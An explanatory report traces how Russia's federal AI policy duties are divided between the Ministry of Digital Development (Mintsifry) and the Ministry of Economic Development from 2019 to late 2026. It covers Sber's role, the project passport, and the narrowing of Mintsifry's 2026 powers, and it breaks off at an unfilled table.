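# How Russia Divides AI Policy Between the Digital Development Ministry (Mintsifry) and the Ministry of Economic Development

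## Which duties are divided, and which documents assign them

Russia's federal government divides its work on artificial intelligence mainly between two ministries. The Ministry of Economic Development led this work from 2019 to 2024. The Ministry of Digital Development, Communications and Mass Media (Mintsifry) led it before that, when it was still the communications ministry, and has been taking it back in stages since 2024. Most recently, in November 2026, the government widened Mintsifry's powers over AI, as ComNews reported in *Минцифры получило новые полномочия в сфере ИИ* (2026). Since 2019 neither ministry has held all of the separate duties that make up AI policy, and different kinds of document assign them.

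President Vladimir Putin sets national goals by decree. Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin leads the government that has to meet them and appoints people to particular tasks by order. The deputy prime ministers rank between him and the ministries, and each supervises several fields. Dmitry Chernyshenko and Dmitry Grigorenko are the two who matter for AI. The Ministry of Economic Development makes economic policy, and Mintsifry is responsible for telecommunications, information technology and the media. Sber (Sberbank), Russia's largest bank, is majority-owned by the state. It develops its own AI models and has been the government's partner in planning the AI field since 2019.

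### What the national strategy requires of the government

Putin approved a national AI strategy running to 2030 on 10 October 2019, in Decree No. 490, *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation*. He also ordered the government to approve a federal project called "Artificial Intelligence" by 15 December 2019, report to him on progress every year, and set money aside in each draft budget from 2020 to 2030. A federal project is a budgeted programme of measures with yearly targets. This one was to be part of a larger national programme, Digital Economy.

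The strategy attached to the decree has six objectives, covering research, software, data, hardware, trained people (along with public awareness), and legal regulation. To meet them, the government had to draw up an action plan with target values for 2024 and 2030, coordinate the work and monitor it, with help from an association of AI companies and research organisations. The Government Commission on Digital Development, a standing interministerial body, was to coordinate all participants, from regional authorities to state companies.

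The decree and the strategy assign every task to "the Government" without naming a ministry. The division of duties between ministries appears in the documents that the government issued to carry out the strategy.

The strategy was due for amendment every three years under its own terms, but the revision took a little over four. It was adopted as Decree No. 124 of 15 February 2024 (Digital Policy Alert, *Adopted Amendments to the National Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence*). The changes ran to around 40 pages, according to the news agency TASS, and the revised text cites foreign sanctions and the market changes of 2022 and 2023 among the reasons for them. *Russia Updates National AI Strategy* (Werner, 2024) reports that the government had until 1 July 2024 to write AI into the national data economy programme, the successor to Digital Economy. It also reports that federal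 agencies had to follow the strategy in their own planning documents, while regional and local governments were only recommended to do so. The revised strategy lists low use of AI in government among the country's problems. With every federal agency required to plan for AI, the duty of checking that the plans exist and fit together became more important.

### Five duties and one supervisory role

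The federal project's governing document is its passport, which sets the targets, measures and budget and lists the officials responsible for them. The AI project's passport, *Паспорт федерального проекта "Искусственный интеллект"* (2020), is an annex to the minutes of the Government Commission on Digital Development for 27 August 2020, eight months after Putin's deadline. It covers 2021 to 2024, with planned funding of 36.3 billion roubles, including 29.4 billion from the federal budget.

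Three officials appear at the top. Deputy Prime Minister Chernyshenko was the curator, who supervises from above the ministries. Oksana Tarasenko, a deputy minister of economic development, was the head, who answers for the results. Rustam Tikhonov, a department director in the same ministry, was the administrator, who handles the daily work. The first of the five duties, running the federal project, consists of the work of the head and the administrator.

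Managing the roadmap is a separate duty from managing the federal project, though the names are easily confused. The roadmap is a plan for AI as a "high-technology direction". It is based on an agreement of intent, in which a state-linked company undertakes to help the government develop one field of technology. Under the agreement with Sber, the bank prepares the roadmap and the government approves it, according to the Ministry of Economic Development's *Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The roadmap includes the results of the federal project and adds measures by two organisations outside the ministries, Sber and the Russian Direct Investment Fund, a state fund. In 2019 the Ministry of Economic Development became responsible for coordinating the roadmap's implementation.

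Funding and steering research is the duty shared most widely beyond the two ministries. The 2020 passport provided for state support to at least six AI research centres a year, at a planned cost of 7.3 billion roubles over four years. The Academy of Cryptography was to receive 100 million roubles to study the security of AI in state information systems. Much of the steering came with no project money. The Ministry of Science and Higher Education had to adjust its existing research programmes, and those of the Russian Academy of Sciences, so that Russian scientists published more on AI. It then had to report to the government each year, in a text agreed with the Ministry of Economic Development. The science ministry's *В 2024 году публикации по теме «Искусственный интеллект» превысили контрольные значения* counts 165 AI articles in top-quartile journals for 2024, against a plan of 90.

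Drafting rules means preparing the laws and resolutions on AI that parliament, the president or the government then adopt. In the 2020 passport, this was a small item with no budget. It consisted of a timetable for legal acts, on which the Ministry of Economic Development would report every year from 2022. Technical standards were a separate item, assigned to a standards committee, with a target of 111 by 2024. A passport expires with its project, but a ministry's standing right to draft rules comes from its statute, the government resolution that lists its powers. Mintsifry's statute is Resolution No. 418 of 2 June 2008, whose amendment CNews described in *Минцифры получит полномочия координировать внедрение ИИ в России* (2026). A federal law on large AI models that Putin signed in July 2026 also defines the powers of the president, the government and the federal agencies over the use of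 AI, according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026).

The remaining duty is coordinating adoption, which means getting other ministries and agencies to use AI in their own work and to promote it in the industries they oversee. One ministry may handle both this and rule-making, but the draft amendments to Mintsifry's statute treated them as separate powers, according to *Минцифры наделяется полномочиями по развитию искусственного интеллекта* (Российская газета, 2026).

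The 2020 passport shows that a coordinator may have little to work with. It has seventeen measures on adoption: five for sectors of the economy, ten for individual ministries and agencies, from the emergencies ministry to the patent office, and two for monitoring. Some of the targets were large, such as 5,000 driverless vehicles on public transport infrastructure by 2024. Yet the budget tables have dashes in place of sums for all seventeen, with a note that any federal money would come through each ministry's own digital transformation programme. The money stayed with the ministries being coordinated, and the coordinating side had a timetable and an index of how far each agency had got with AI.

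A deputy prime minister supervises this work as curator. He does not run the project, draft the rules or pay for research, but he outranks the people who do, so he can press several ministries at once, which no single minister can. Chernyshenko held the post in 2020. By about late 2024 the curator was Grigorenko, according to *National strategy*, a page of the National portal in the field of AI. On 18 November 2026 Life.ru reported, in *От искусственного интеллекта до беспилотников* (2026), that Mishustin had approved a new set of curators and project heads and had given AI and digitalisation to Chernyshenko.

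Grigorenko's other AI post comes from a separate document, order No. 435-r, which Mishustin signed in March 2026. The order sets the membership of a new government subcommittee that coordinates the use of AI and names Grigorenko as its head, according to KKMP's *The Russian government has established a subcommittee on the development and implementation* (2026). Replacing the curator does not automatically change who chairs the subcommittee.

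### Why "responsible for AI" is ambiguous

The documents differ in who issues them and in what they can settle.

| Document | Who issues it | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential decree | The president | Goals, and tasks for the government as a whole | No. 490 (2019), revised by No. 124 (2024) |
| Ministry statute | The government, by resolution | A ministry's standing powers, such as drafting rules or coordinating adoption | No. 418 (2008), for Mintsifry |
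| Prime minister's order | The prime minister | Which person holds a particular post | No. 435-r (2026), on the 2026 subcommittee |
| Passport | In 2020, the Government Commission on Digital Development | One project's targets, budget and officials, for a fixed term | Passport of 27 August 2020 |
| Agreement of intent | The government and a company, jointly | Who prepares the roadmap | Agreement with Sber (2019) |

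The documents also differ in how long they last. The 2020 passport expired on 31 December 2024, and the roles it assigned ended then unless a later document renewed them, whereas a ministry's statute has no end date. A ministry can therefore lose the federal project but keep a power that its statute gives it, or gain the project years before its statute is amended.

Reference works disagree about which ministry is responsible for AI policy. The OECD policy database's entry on Russia's strategy, *National Strategy for AI Development*, last updated in November 2023, lists Mintsifry and the government as the responsible bodies, although the AI project's passport still assigned the project to the Ministry of Economic Development at that date. In 2021, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, called the Ministry of Economic Development "the main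 AI policymaking body of the Russian government" in its introduction to a 2019 notice from that ministry.

Both descriptions can be defended, because the AI project was part of a larger programme under different management. The Ministry of Economic Development was responsible for the AI project, but a presentation on the larger Digital Economy programme, *Цифровизация государства*, lists Maksut Shadaev, the minister of digital development, as the programme's head. The OECD entry may name Mintsifry because of this role, though it gives no reason for the choice. The strategy the entry describes assigns nothing to either ministry.

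### One measure traced through the documents: grants to small firms

A single line of the 2020 passport can involve four parties. The passport includes grants to small companies that develop, apply or sell AI products, with a cumulative target of at least 140 firms in 2021, 206 in 2022, 433 in 2023 and 569 by 2024.

The government had to adopt a resolution setting the subsidy rules before any grants could be paid. The passport scheduled this resolution for 2021. The money would then go from the federal budget to a state fund for small innovative enterprises, which would pay the firms through four grant programmes, ranging from start-up support to help bringing a product to market. Tarasenko, as head of the project, was responsible for the target. Chernyshenko, as curator, supervised the whole project, including her work.

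The planned cost was 7.08 billion roubles over the four years, all of it federal. That is about 12.4 million roubles for each of the 569 firms, but the average grant would be smaller because the same budget line also had to fund at least 66 teams writing open-source AI libraries and an accelerator programme with 580 projects. The same passport also sets a broader target of 1,199 by 2024, which counts every AI developer with state support under the project.

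At least four parties were responsible for the grants: the government for the subsidy rules, the fund for the payments, a deputy economy minister for the number of firms, and a deputy prime minister for ensuring that she delivered that number. Mintsifry had no part in the measure, although its minister headed the national programme that included the grants.

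## The Ministry of Economic Development's lead and Sber's part in it

Before the Ministry of Economic Development took over AI policy in late 2019, the communications ministry handled AI as one of seven technologies in the Digital Technologies federal project, alongside 5G, robotics, virtual reality, blockchain, quantum computing and new production technologies. The government had state-owned companies write the plans for developing them. Petrella, Miller and Cooper (2021) report in *Russia’s Artificial Intelligence Strategy* that quantum computing went to Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation, and AI to the bank Sber. Sber kept that job after the Ministry of Economic Development took over.

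### The transfer of late 2019

Oksana Tarasenko, the deputy economy minister responsible for AI, explained the change in December 2019. AI had at first counted as an "end-to-end" digital technology, meaning one with uses across many industries. She said it had since become too important to the economy for that status, and that the goals of the AI federal project now matched her ministry's. Interfax's *Russian Econ Ministry creating artificial intelligence dept* quotes nobody from the ministry that lost responsibility for AI to hers.

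She also announced that the ministry would turn its department of strategic development and innovation into a new department for AI and innovation under Pavel Khristenko. Eight months later, the federal project's passport listed Rustam Tikhonov as director of a department with the old name, so the new one does not seem to have lasted.

The handover took months. Tarasenko's slides for an expert panel in October 2019 already present the AI federal project, with a draft budget and targets, but still show the communications ministry among the bodies handling support for the seven technologies. The planning documents also overlapped. The Carnegie Endowment's *Developing Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (2020) found "some confusion" over the instruments of AI policy. Sber had written a roadmap under the Digital Technologies project and also developed the separate AI project, which the Ministry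 of Economic Development was supposed to oversee.

### Who wrote the national strategy

The Ministry of Economic Development's web page lists the "formulation and approval" of the national strategy among its completed tasks for 2019. According to outside accounts, Sber drafted the strategy.

Putin involved Sber from the start. After a meeting on 15 January 2019, he told the government to develop approaches to a strategy "with the participation of Sberbank of Russia and other interested organizations" and to send him proposals by 25 February. Samuel Bendett, a specialist on Russian military technology, quotes the instruction in *Putin Orders Up a National AI Strategy* (2019). Bendett's *Russia Racing to Complete National AI Strategy by June 15* (2019) reports that on 27 February Putin set a deadline of 15 June for the strategy itself. In May he ordered Sber to combine the proposals, and the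 bank's draft reached him that summer, according to Bendett's *Sneak Preview* (2019).

Petrella and colleagues mention reported contributions from other companies, including Yandex and Mail.ru, Russia's two big internet companies, and the oil company Gazprom Neft. Tarasenko's slides also describe leading AI companies as active in writing the strategy. Sber was still the main drafter, and the ministry's "completed" task was probably to take the text through the government before Putin approved it in October.

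Sber's draft proposed tax incentives for private investment in AI, rules for access to government data, and rules dividing liability for damage among the owners and developers of AI systems and the suppliers of data, all of which would affect companies like Sber. According to Bendett, researchers at the Russian Academy of Sciences objected that the draft defined artificial intelligence incorrectly, left "data exchange" unclear and gave imprecise instructions for training teachers.

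### The agreement of intent and the 2019 subcommittee

Government order No. 1484-r of 8 July 2019 gave a formal basis to Sber's task of preparing the roadmap for the government's approval. Tarasenko's slides list this order beside the agreement of intent, and order No. 1964-r of 3 September beside a parallel agreement with the Russian Direct Investment Fund, which was to help find investors. The slides class the measures under both agreements as private funding and non-state activity, so the Ministry of Economic Development was coordinating a good deal of spending that it did not control.

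The slides list this roadmap separately from an earlier one for "neurotechnologies and artificial intelligence", which Sber wrote under the Digital Technologies project. Petrella and colleagues put the earlier roadmap's cost at 392 billion roubles for 2020 to 2024, of which 56.8 billion would come from the budget. By February 2020 the planned total was 244 billion, including 91 billion from the federal budget. Petrella and colleagues treat this as a cut to the same roadmap, but it may equally be the first costing of the new one, since the later plan gives the Russian Direct Investment Fund a role. Either way, the state's expected share rose from about 15 per cent to 37 per cent, because the money expected from other sources fell by more than half.

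Sber offered 112 billion of the 244 billion roubles, including almost 55 billion for AI in its own business. Another 34 billion would go to AI software, 13 billion to research and 4.5 billion to better data. Sber would presumably have spent some of this money without any roadmap. The October 2019 slides give an indicative range of 120 to 150 billion roubles for the bank's AI spending to 2024. The largest part, 75 to 84 billion, covers its staff, their training and companies in its own group.

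The government created the subcommittee on 23 November 2019, by Resolution No. 1500, to coordinate federal agencies, businesses and research organisations. The economy minister co-chaired it with Herman Gref, Sber's chief executive and a former economy minister. According to the ministry's page, the subcommittee considered proposals on AI, coordinated the federal project and assisted with the roadmap. It was also tasked with implementing the government's agreement with Sber, so Gref co-chaired the body responsible for carrying out a deal with the bank he ran.

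The first ministerial co-chair was almost certainly Maxim Oreshkin. The same page lists Maxim Reshetnikov as minister and is dated 4 December 2019, but Reshetnikov took office only in January 2020, so the ministry must have updated the page without changing the date. Tarasenko's slides list Oreshkin and Gref as heads of the planned subcommittee, and an account by Invest in Regions, a Russian investment portal, confirms that Oreshkin was still minister when he spoke at Sber's AI Journey conference in November 2019.

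### What the lead gave the ministry

The Ministry of Economic Development supplied the head and the administrator of the AI project, and it also had a say in what other ministries reported. The science ministry had to agree its yearly AI reports with it, and the 2020 passport applies the same rule to the education ministry's reports on AI in schools and the industry ministry's reports on AI hardware. The Ministry of Economic Development could therefore dispute another ministry's account of its progress, but it could not reallocate that ministry's money.

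The ministry also helped decide how many state-funded university places AI courses would get, and the programme of technical standards needed its consent. In 2021 it had to issue an order with rules for deciding whether a project funded under the passport counted as an AI project. A centre of expertise would monitor the overall project and the national strategy, and report to the ministry every year.

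The project's budget fell from 111 billion roubles in Tarasenko's October 2019 slides to 36.3 billion in the August 2020 passport. Its goals also changed. The draft's first indicator was sales of Russian AI products and services, which were to grow from 2.1 billion roubles in 2018 to 80.1 billion in 2024. The passport has no sales target. Its three main indicators, which a ministry can influence more easily than it can influence sales, are papers at top conferences, the number of trained specialists, and the share of federal agencies carrying out AI plans.

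Writing the subsidy rules was probably the most tangible part of the Ministry of Economic Development's lead. In January 2021 the ministry published seven draft resolutions that would distribute slightly more than 16.5 billion roubles from the federal budget over three years. The table adds up the yearly amounts in the ministry's *Draft Resolutions have been Prepared Concerning the Allocation of 16.5 Billion Rubles* (2021).

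| Recipient | Purpose | Planned for 2021–2023, billion roubles |
|---|---|---|
| AI research centres | Research, including "strong" AI and ethics | 5.2 |
| State fund for small innovative enterprises | Grants to small firms and open-source developers, and an accelerator | 5.1 |
| Skolkovo Foundation, which runs a technology hub near Moscow | Pilot projects in priority industries | 3.9 |
| University 20.35 | School and student projects, adult training | 0.9 |
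| Analytical Centre for the Government | The centre of expertise | 0.7 |
| Russia – Country of Possibilities | Hackathons and lectures | 0.5 |
| National Priorities | A publicity campaign to raise trust in AI | 0.2 |

Sber is not among the recipients. It could still join as a partner, because under the draft rules each research centre was expected to recruit at least one company.

The science ministry's results for 2024 are above target on every measure it gives. Besides the journal articles, Russian researchers published 111 papers at top AI conferences, against a plan of 90 and up from 33 in 2019. Russia's Hirsch index in AI reached 78 against a plan of 56, according to the science ministry, which means that 78 Russian papers had at least 78 citations each. These are national totals, so they include work that the project may not have funded. They also cover only publications, so they are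 little help in judging how well the ministry ran the rest of the project.

### Sber's roles up to 2026

Sber also had formal roles that did not depend on which ministry led. In November 2019, according to bne IntelliNews' *Sberbank to create AI alliance, launches supercomputer* (2019), Gref announced an alliance of Sber, Yandex, Mail.ru, the mobile operator MTS, Gazprom Neft and the Russian Direct Investment Fund. The Carnegie Endowment expected this AI Alliance to coordinate companies and scientists in carrying out the national strategy. It also expected the alliance to lobby for simpler procedures and for business to have a say in laws on driverless transport and data, a role in some tension with the first.

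Alexander Vedyakhin, Gref's first deputy at Sber, now chairs the alliance's supervisory board. In July 2026 he said that the alliance had played an important part in drafting the AI bill, and that the heads of its member companies sit on a presidential AI task force and lead key working groups there. This account comes from the AI Alliance (2026) itself, so how much influence it has is open to doubt, but the task force seats are a matter of fact.

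The bank's part in regulation goes further back. PLUSworld (2020), a trade publication on payments, describes Sber as the federal AI competence centre. The passport requires a "competence centre" for the AI project to report to the Ministry of Economic Development every year on the progress of AI regulation. If the two are the same, a company subject to the rules was giving the ministry its yearly report on them. Andrey Neznamov, a director at Sber, chairs the commission that implements Russia's AI ethics code, according to the AI Alliance's *AI Ethics Advisory Council*. He and two Sber colleagues also co-wrote *What is “Regulatory Path” for Russia?*, an academic article on the country's model of AI regulation.

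Sber calls itself the government's largest partner in supporting the AI research centres. The AI Alliance's *Sberbank Summarized the Company's Research Activities in 2025* (2026) reports that more than 600 scientists from 11 centres work with the bank. Sber also carried out a foresight study of AI with HSE University in Moscow, and the results are to inform the government's unified programme of AI research. Participants discussed the early findings at a session of the coordination centre that Deputy Prime Minister Chernyshenko heads.

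Putin has also instructed Sber directly, as he did over the draft strategy in May 2019. RFE/RL (2025) reports that at the end of 2024 he instructed both the government and Sber to deepen cooperation with China on AI. The instruction, as quoted by Verdict, covers "technological research and development", a field in which a ministry would normally receive the order and then bring in companies.

### The conflict of interest

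Critics have complained about the dominance of the state and its companies in AI policy since the strategy was adopted in 2019. Defense One's *Russia’s AI Quest is State-Driven* (2019) noted that critics wanted a larger role for private business. An opinion article in The Moscow Times (2019) argued that neither Sber nor the Kremlin should run AI experiments without a broad and impartial public debate. CNA (2021), an American research organisation, found that the government was still carrying out its AI plans largely through state-owned businesses.

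The more specific charge is that Sber helps to write policy from which it benefits. The best evidence is Gref's place on the 2019 subcommittee, because the subcommittee's own list of tasks supports the charge without any guess about motives. A case from Moscow is also suggestive. RUSSOFT's *Moscow city aims to launch experimental platform for AI technologies* (2019) reports that in August 2019 Sber was discussing an experimental AI regime with the city and national authorities that would give participants legal and tax privileges and the use of the capital's data. Two months later Tarasenko's slides listed a law on such regimes, with an experiment in Moscow, among the national policy goals for 2024. Moscow had its own reasons to want the regime, though, and other companies could presumably have joined.

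Sber's defenders can point to money and expertise that the government did not have. The bank offered more for the roadmap than the federal budget did. In 2019 it launched Christofari, then the most powerful supercomputer in Russia and the 29th in the world, according to the Carnegie Endowment. In TASS's *Putin says AI technologies are the future*, Gref put Sber's investment in AI at about $1 billion a year in 2023, with a return of $3 billion. That return is a good reason to ask for the bank's advice, but it also shows how much Sber might gain from favourable rules.

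It is less clear whether the government had an alternative to Sber. Petrella and colleagues describe a private sector short of investment after a decade of slow growth, but they also argue that the Kremlin sidelined Yandex, the country's largest technology company, because it distrusted it. On that view, Sber's position owed as much to political trust as to skill. "Sidelined" is a little strong for a company that reportedly contributed to the strategy and helped found the AI Alliance, but Yandex never had an agreement, a roadmap or a co-chair's seat comparable to Sber's. Petrella and colleagues add that state-owned firms are mostly less productive than private ones and face too little competition to innovate well. Russia's results also give Sber's defenders little support. In July 2026 the economist Aleksei Kiselev argued that Russia was largely absent from the global conversation about AI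 and blamed stalled institutions, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia is not even a contender in the global AI race* (2026).

The charge is therefore fair as a criticism of how the government arranged the work, but it remains unproven that Sber enriched itself. The bank received none of the seven subsidies directly. The neurotechnology roadmap also went through several revisions before it passed, so government approval was not a formality. But the main check on Sber's proposals was a ministry that relied on the bank for the drafts and much of the money, and whose minister was co-chair with the bank's chief executive.

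## The move to Mintsifry and the duties that stayed behind

The Ministry of Economic Development lost its first AI duty in September 2024, when an order signed by Mishustin made Mintsifry the federal body responsible for AI as a "high-technology direction", the field that the roadmap covers. DataGuidance's *Russia* reports that the National Centre for AI Development, a government body, announced the order on 1 August and that it took effect a month later. The order reversed part of the 2019 transfer, but research policy stayed with the Ministry of Economic Development.

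### The roadmap and the federal project

The roadmap that Mintsifry took over runs to 2030. The Government Commission on Digital Development approved it on 7 December 2022. In October 2023 the government drew on its reserve fund to pay for some of the measures (*Распоряжение от 5 октября 2023 г. № 2715-р*). The ministry in charge of the roadmap is responsible for these measures, but that role does not give it the right to regulate AI.

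The news site SecurityLab, drawing on the business outlet RBC, dates Mintsifry's appointment to 2022 in *Минцифры готовят роль главного регулятора ИИ в России* (2026). DataGuidance described the order before it took effect, so 2024 is the safer date. The 2024 order may have amended one from 2022, which would explain the discrepancy.

According to SecurityLab, Mintsifry also took over leadership of the federal project from the Ministry of Economic Development in 2024. The article may be loosely describing the roadmap order, but later evidence supports its claim. The project became part of the Data Economy national project in 2025, so a change of leadership in 2024 would fit the timing. In July 2026 the government's newspaper, Российская газета, presented Mintsifry's proposed new powers as part of the ministry's work on the AI project.

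Although Mintsifry led the project, the Ministry of Economic Development decided who received some of its money. In June 2025 the ministry chose seven AI research centres in a competition under the same federal project, according to Skoltech (2025), a technical university near Moscow and one of the winners. Each centre was to receive about 301 million roubles in 2025 and 375 million in 2026, or 2.1 billion and 2.6 billion for all seven. Mintsifry was planning to provide up to 10 billion roubles a year in cheap loans and grants for pilot tests of AI, according to Kommersant in *Правительство рассмотрит расширение полномочий Минцифры по координации ИИ* (2026). If the government approves the full amount, Mintsifry will have several times as much to distribute as the research competition does, but for different purposes.

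The government does not seem to have explained the 2024 move publicly, so any reason for it is an inference. One possible reason is administrative convenience, since Mintsifry's minister already headed the Digital Economy programme and the AI project could join the same ministry when that programme's successor began. Another is the revised strategy's concern about low use of AI in government. Mintsifry operates GosTech, the state's shared platform for digital services, and could offer AI tools to other agencies through it. Interfax reported AI's importance to the economy as the reason for the 2019 transfer, but that applied just as much in 2024, so it cannot explain the return.

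### What Mintsifry asked for in 2026

Until 2026, Russian law named no single regulator for AI. According to SecurityLab, the Ministry of Economic Development helped prepare the official concept for regulating AI and robotics, and the science ministry handled educational standards. The Federal Security Service (FSB) and the Federal Service for Technical and Export Control dealt with AI in critical infrastructure. The government's rules of procedure already required other bodies to send Mintsifry their draft acts on AI, but this technical step gave it no authority over the field.

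On 3 July 2026 the government's portal for draft legislation published amendments that Mintsifry had written to its own statute. They would have given the ministry 20 more functions. It would have shaped state policy on AI, drafted laws and lesser regulations, and approved other bodies' documents on AI. It would also have devised tax breaks and grants for developers, regulated access to state data for training models, supported data centres and helped review educational standards.

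Российская газета adds that Mintsifry would coordinate the adoption of AI in government and key industries, set priorities for it, review the regions' digital transformation programmes and develop international cooperation. The newspaper says the ministry would "participate" in making policy, which is more modest wording than SecurityLab's.

The power to approve other bodies' documents mattered most for the division of duties, because a ministry with that power can hold up a draft rather than only comment on it. If the government had adopted this text, the Ministry of Economic Development would have needed Mintsifry's consent for its own documents on AI, presumably including those on research.

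The supporting papers estimated that almost 28,000 companies and sole traders could come under regulation, at a cost to business of between 300 million and 3 billion roubles over six years. The range is wide because the draft set out powers without imposing any requirement on companies. Its drafters called the calculation hypothetical.

This time Mintsifry gave its reasons. Its press service told Российская газета that the amendments would create a single approach to AI in public administration and bring existing documents into line with legislation. By August, CNews was describing a more ambitious draft that would make Mintsifry the single centre for regulating AI, in the interests of the security of society and the state, and would send all federal AI bills through it.

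The ministry had hoped the amendments would take effect on 1 September, but the government did not take them up until 3 November. By then its press service was describing them differently, as functions for the "detailed coordination" of AI adoption.

### What the government granted

The result was Resolution No. 1461, which amends the statute. ComNews reported on 10 November that the resolution gives Mintsifry three tasks. The ministry will analyse the development of large foundation models and work out improvements to the rules on them. It will also advise state and local bodies on developing and using such models, and devise incentives for companies to develop and use them. The bill Mintsifry prepared defines a large foundation model as one that has at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and can perform intellectual tasks at or above human level.

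| Subject | Drafts of July and August 2026 | Resolution No. 1461, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and rules | State policy and legislation on AI in general | Improving the rules on large foundation models |
| Other bodies' AI documents | Mintsifry approves them, and all federal AI bills pass through it | No mention |
| Adoption | Coordination across government and key industries | Advice to state and local bodies on large foundation models |
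| Support for developers | Tax breaks, grants and access to state data | Incentives for large foundation models |
| Training, data centres, international cooperation | Included | No mention |

On this account, other bodies do not need Mintsifry's approval for their AI bills, though the older rule that they must send it their drafts presumably still applies. Suppose the health ministry writes a bill on software that analyses X-rays with a small, specialised model. Mintsifry could have blocked the bill under the summer drafts. Under the resolution, it would receive a copy, but the subject would fall outside its new powers.

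ComNews paraphrases the resolution, so its summary may leave out some of the coordinating functions that the government announced a week earlier. But two statements favour the narrow reading. Nikita Vekesser, who leads AI products at the software company Orion Soft, also told ComNews that the resolution set out Mintsifry's powers over large foundation models. The ministry said the change was meant to bring its statute into line with Federal Law No. 243-FZ of 26 July 2026, the law on support for AI.

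That stated reason explains the resolution better than it explains the drafts. The first draft came out more than three weeks before Putin signed the law and covered far more than large models. It was narrowed between August and November, perhaps to fit the law, perhaps because other ministries did not want to submit their bills to Mintsifry, or perhaps for both reasons. These explanations are inferences.

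The resolution still has practical effects. Vyacheslav Degtyarev of K2 NeuroTech, another technology company, pointed out to ComNews that it neither imposes requirements on business nor funds anything, and expected the main effect to come through clearer demand from the public sector. By 27 November, within three weeks of the news of its new powers, Mintsifry had worked with the IT industry to prepare a package of documents on the regulation and development of large models. The news agency Prime reported the package in *Минцифры разработало документы о регулировании ИИ-моделей в России* (2026), as did the business newspaper Vedomosti in *Минцифры разработало правила для развития ИИ* (2026).

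### A separate AI department

Mintsifry also reorganised its staff. One department for AI and big data had handled both the development of AI and its introduction. In July 2026 SecurityLab described a plan for two departments, one to develop AI and information technologies and the other to bring finished AI services into the public sector.

In late October Vedomosti reported, in *Минцифры выделило ИИ и большие данные в два отдельных департамента* (2026), that the ministry had split AI and big data into separate departments. Deputy Minister Grigory Borisenko continues to oversee both. This seems to depart from the July plan, which would have matched the distinction between developing AI and getting agencies to use it. The new structure instead separates AI from the data on which much of it depends.

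### Research policy and SAPFIR

The Ministry of Economic Development kept responsibility for AI research. Its first deputy minister described the ministry in a letter as the federal body responsible for scientific and applied research in AI, according to www1.ru's *Unified AI Research Program to be Launched in Russia*. The ministry was also drafting a resolution, for the government to approve, on how to put together a single national programme of AI research. The programme would cover machine-learning algorithms, computing and data, generative models, and the interaction of people with AI.

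The government planned a new unit at the Skolkovo Foundation, which belongs to the state development corporation VEB.RF, to run this work day to day. *Curator of AI Development Appointed in Russia* (www1.ru, 2024) reported at the end of December that the unit would coordinate the existing research centres, organise the selection of new ones, prepare training for scientists and set standards for using AI in research. The "curator" in the headline is this unit, not the federal project's curator. The Ministry of Economic Development would supervise the unit, which became the Strategic Agency for Supporting and Shaping AI Developments (SAPFIR, from its Russian initials).

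The research centres have come in three waves. The first, in 2021, had six institutions, including Skoltech, HSE University and ITMO University in St Petersburg. In March 2023 the National Centre for AI Development and the Analytical Centre presented the plan for a second wave of six, as d-economy.ru reported in *Представлена концепция отбора исследовательских центров в сфере искусственного интеллекта* (2023). The second wave does applied research for industries such as transport and healthcare. The seven centres of the third wave do more basic research, on subjects including generative models, safety and systems of cooperating AI agents.

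In the third wave, researchers helped choose the priority subjects in a foresight exercise. SAPFIR then managed the competition, and each winner signed an agreement with the Ministry of Economic Development. Industrial partners must cover at least 30 per cent of a centre's budget each year. Skoltech is using its grant to build AI agents for engineering, which should produce and check technical drawings. Trials in the oil and gas industry are due by the end of 2026.

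Deputy Prime Minister Chernyshenko said in the same announcement that the centres produced nearly half of all Russian AI research. He also cited Putin's target for 2030, which seems to be at least 450 papers a year at leading conferences. That would be about four times the 111 papers that the science ministry counted for 2024.

Sources from 2026 mostly confirm that the ministry still has this duty. Its slides with SAPFIR, *Координация научной повестки в области ИИ в России* (2026), present the two as coordinators of the country's AI research agenda and cover the 13 centres of the second and third waves. However, an unnamed source told RBC in July 2026 that a significant part of the AI work had moved from the Ministry of Economic Development to Mintsifry a few months earlier. The source did not specify which part, and none of the powers that ComNews lists in the November resolution concerns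 research policy, so the research duty has probably not moved.

The two ministries' responsibilities for the centres overlap. The second wave of centres runs under the roadmap, which Mintsifry has been responsible for since September 2024, and the third runs under the federal project, which Mintsifry leads. The Ministry of Economic Development coordinates the centres in both waves, even though they count towards plans that Mintsifry is responsible for. If the centres miss their targets, either ministry could reasonably blame the other.

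The slides also warn that proposals to certify every AI model, and a 70-day approval procedure for foreigners who take part in Russian AI research, slow the work down. They do not attribute either to Mintsifry. Still, the ministry that pays for the research now depends on others for many of the rules that govern it, and it has a reason to want those rules to be light.

### Experimental legal regimes

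An experimental legal regime exempts participants from particular rules for a limited time so they can test a technology. Federal Law No. 258-FZ of 31 July 2020 created these regimes, and Law No. 211-FZ of 26 June 2026 amended that law.

The central bank's draft directive, *О внесении изменения в пункт 3.6 Указания Банка России* (2026), shows how the amended law affects applications in finance. An applicant must set out any special conditions that participants will have to follow in place of the usual rules. The applicant must also list the rules that should not apply during the test, or state that no general rules on the activity exist. The latter option seems to let companies test something the law does not yet cover, as is common with new AI products.

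There is less evidence about which ministry is in charge of these regimes than about which is in charge of research. In October 2024 the Ministry of Economic Development was considering a register of inventions and works of art made with AI, in connection with the law on the regimes, according to stit.tech's *The Ministry of Economic Development of Russia has proposed to create a* (2024). The central bank's draft cites the 2026 law without assigning the regimes to any ministry. The published lists of Mintsifry's new powers, in both the drafts and the resolution, don't include the regimes, so the Ministry of Economic Development has most likely kept them. If so, a company that wants to test a large model in a regulated industry may have to deal with Mintsifry about the rules and with the Ministry of Economic Development about an exemption from them.

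### The duties in 2020 and in December 2026

Mishustin also redistributed duties among the deputy prime ministers on 30 October 2026, after Grigorenko had left the government, as Kommersant reported in *Михаил Мишустин распределил обязанности между вице-премьерами* (2026). Chernyshenko now supervises Mintsifry, the Data Economy project and state policy on AI, according to Prime in *Вице-премьер Чернышенко будет отвечать за цифровое развитие* (2026). The roadmap also falls under First Deputy Prime Minister Denis Manturov, who took charge of overall coordination across the high-technology fields in December 2024, as Interfax reported in *Russian Deputy PM Manturov to oversee matters to develop individual high-tech areas* (2024).

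| Duty | Holder in 2020 | Holder in December 2026 | Document |
|---|---|---|---|
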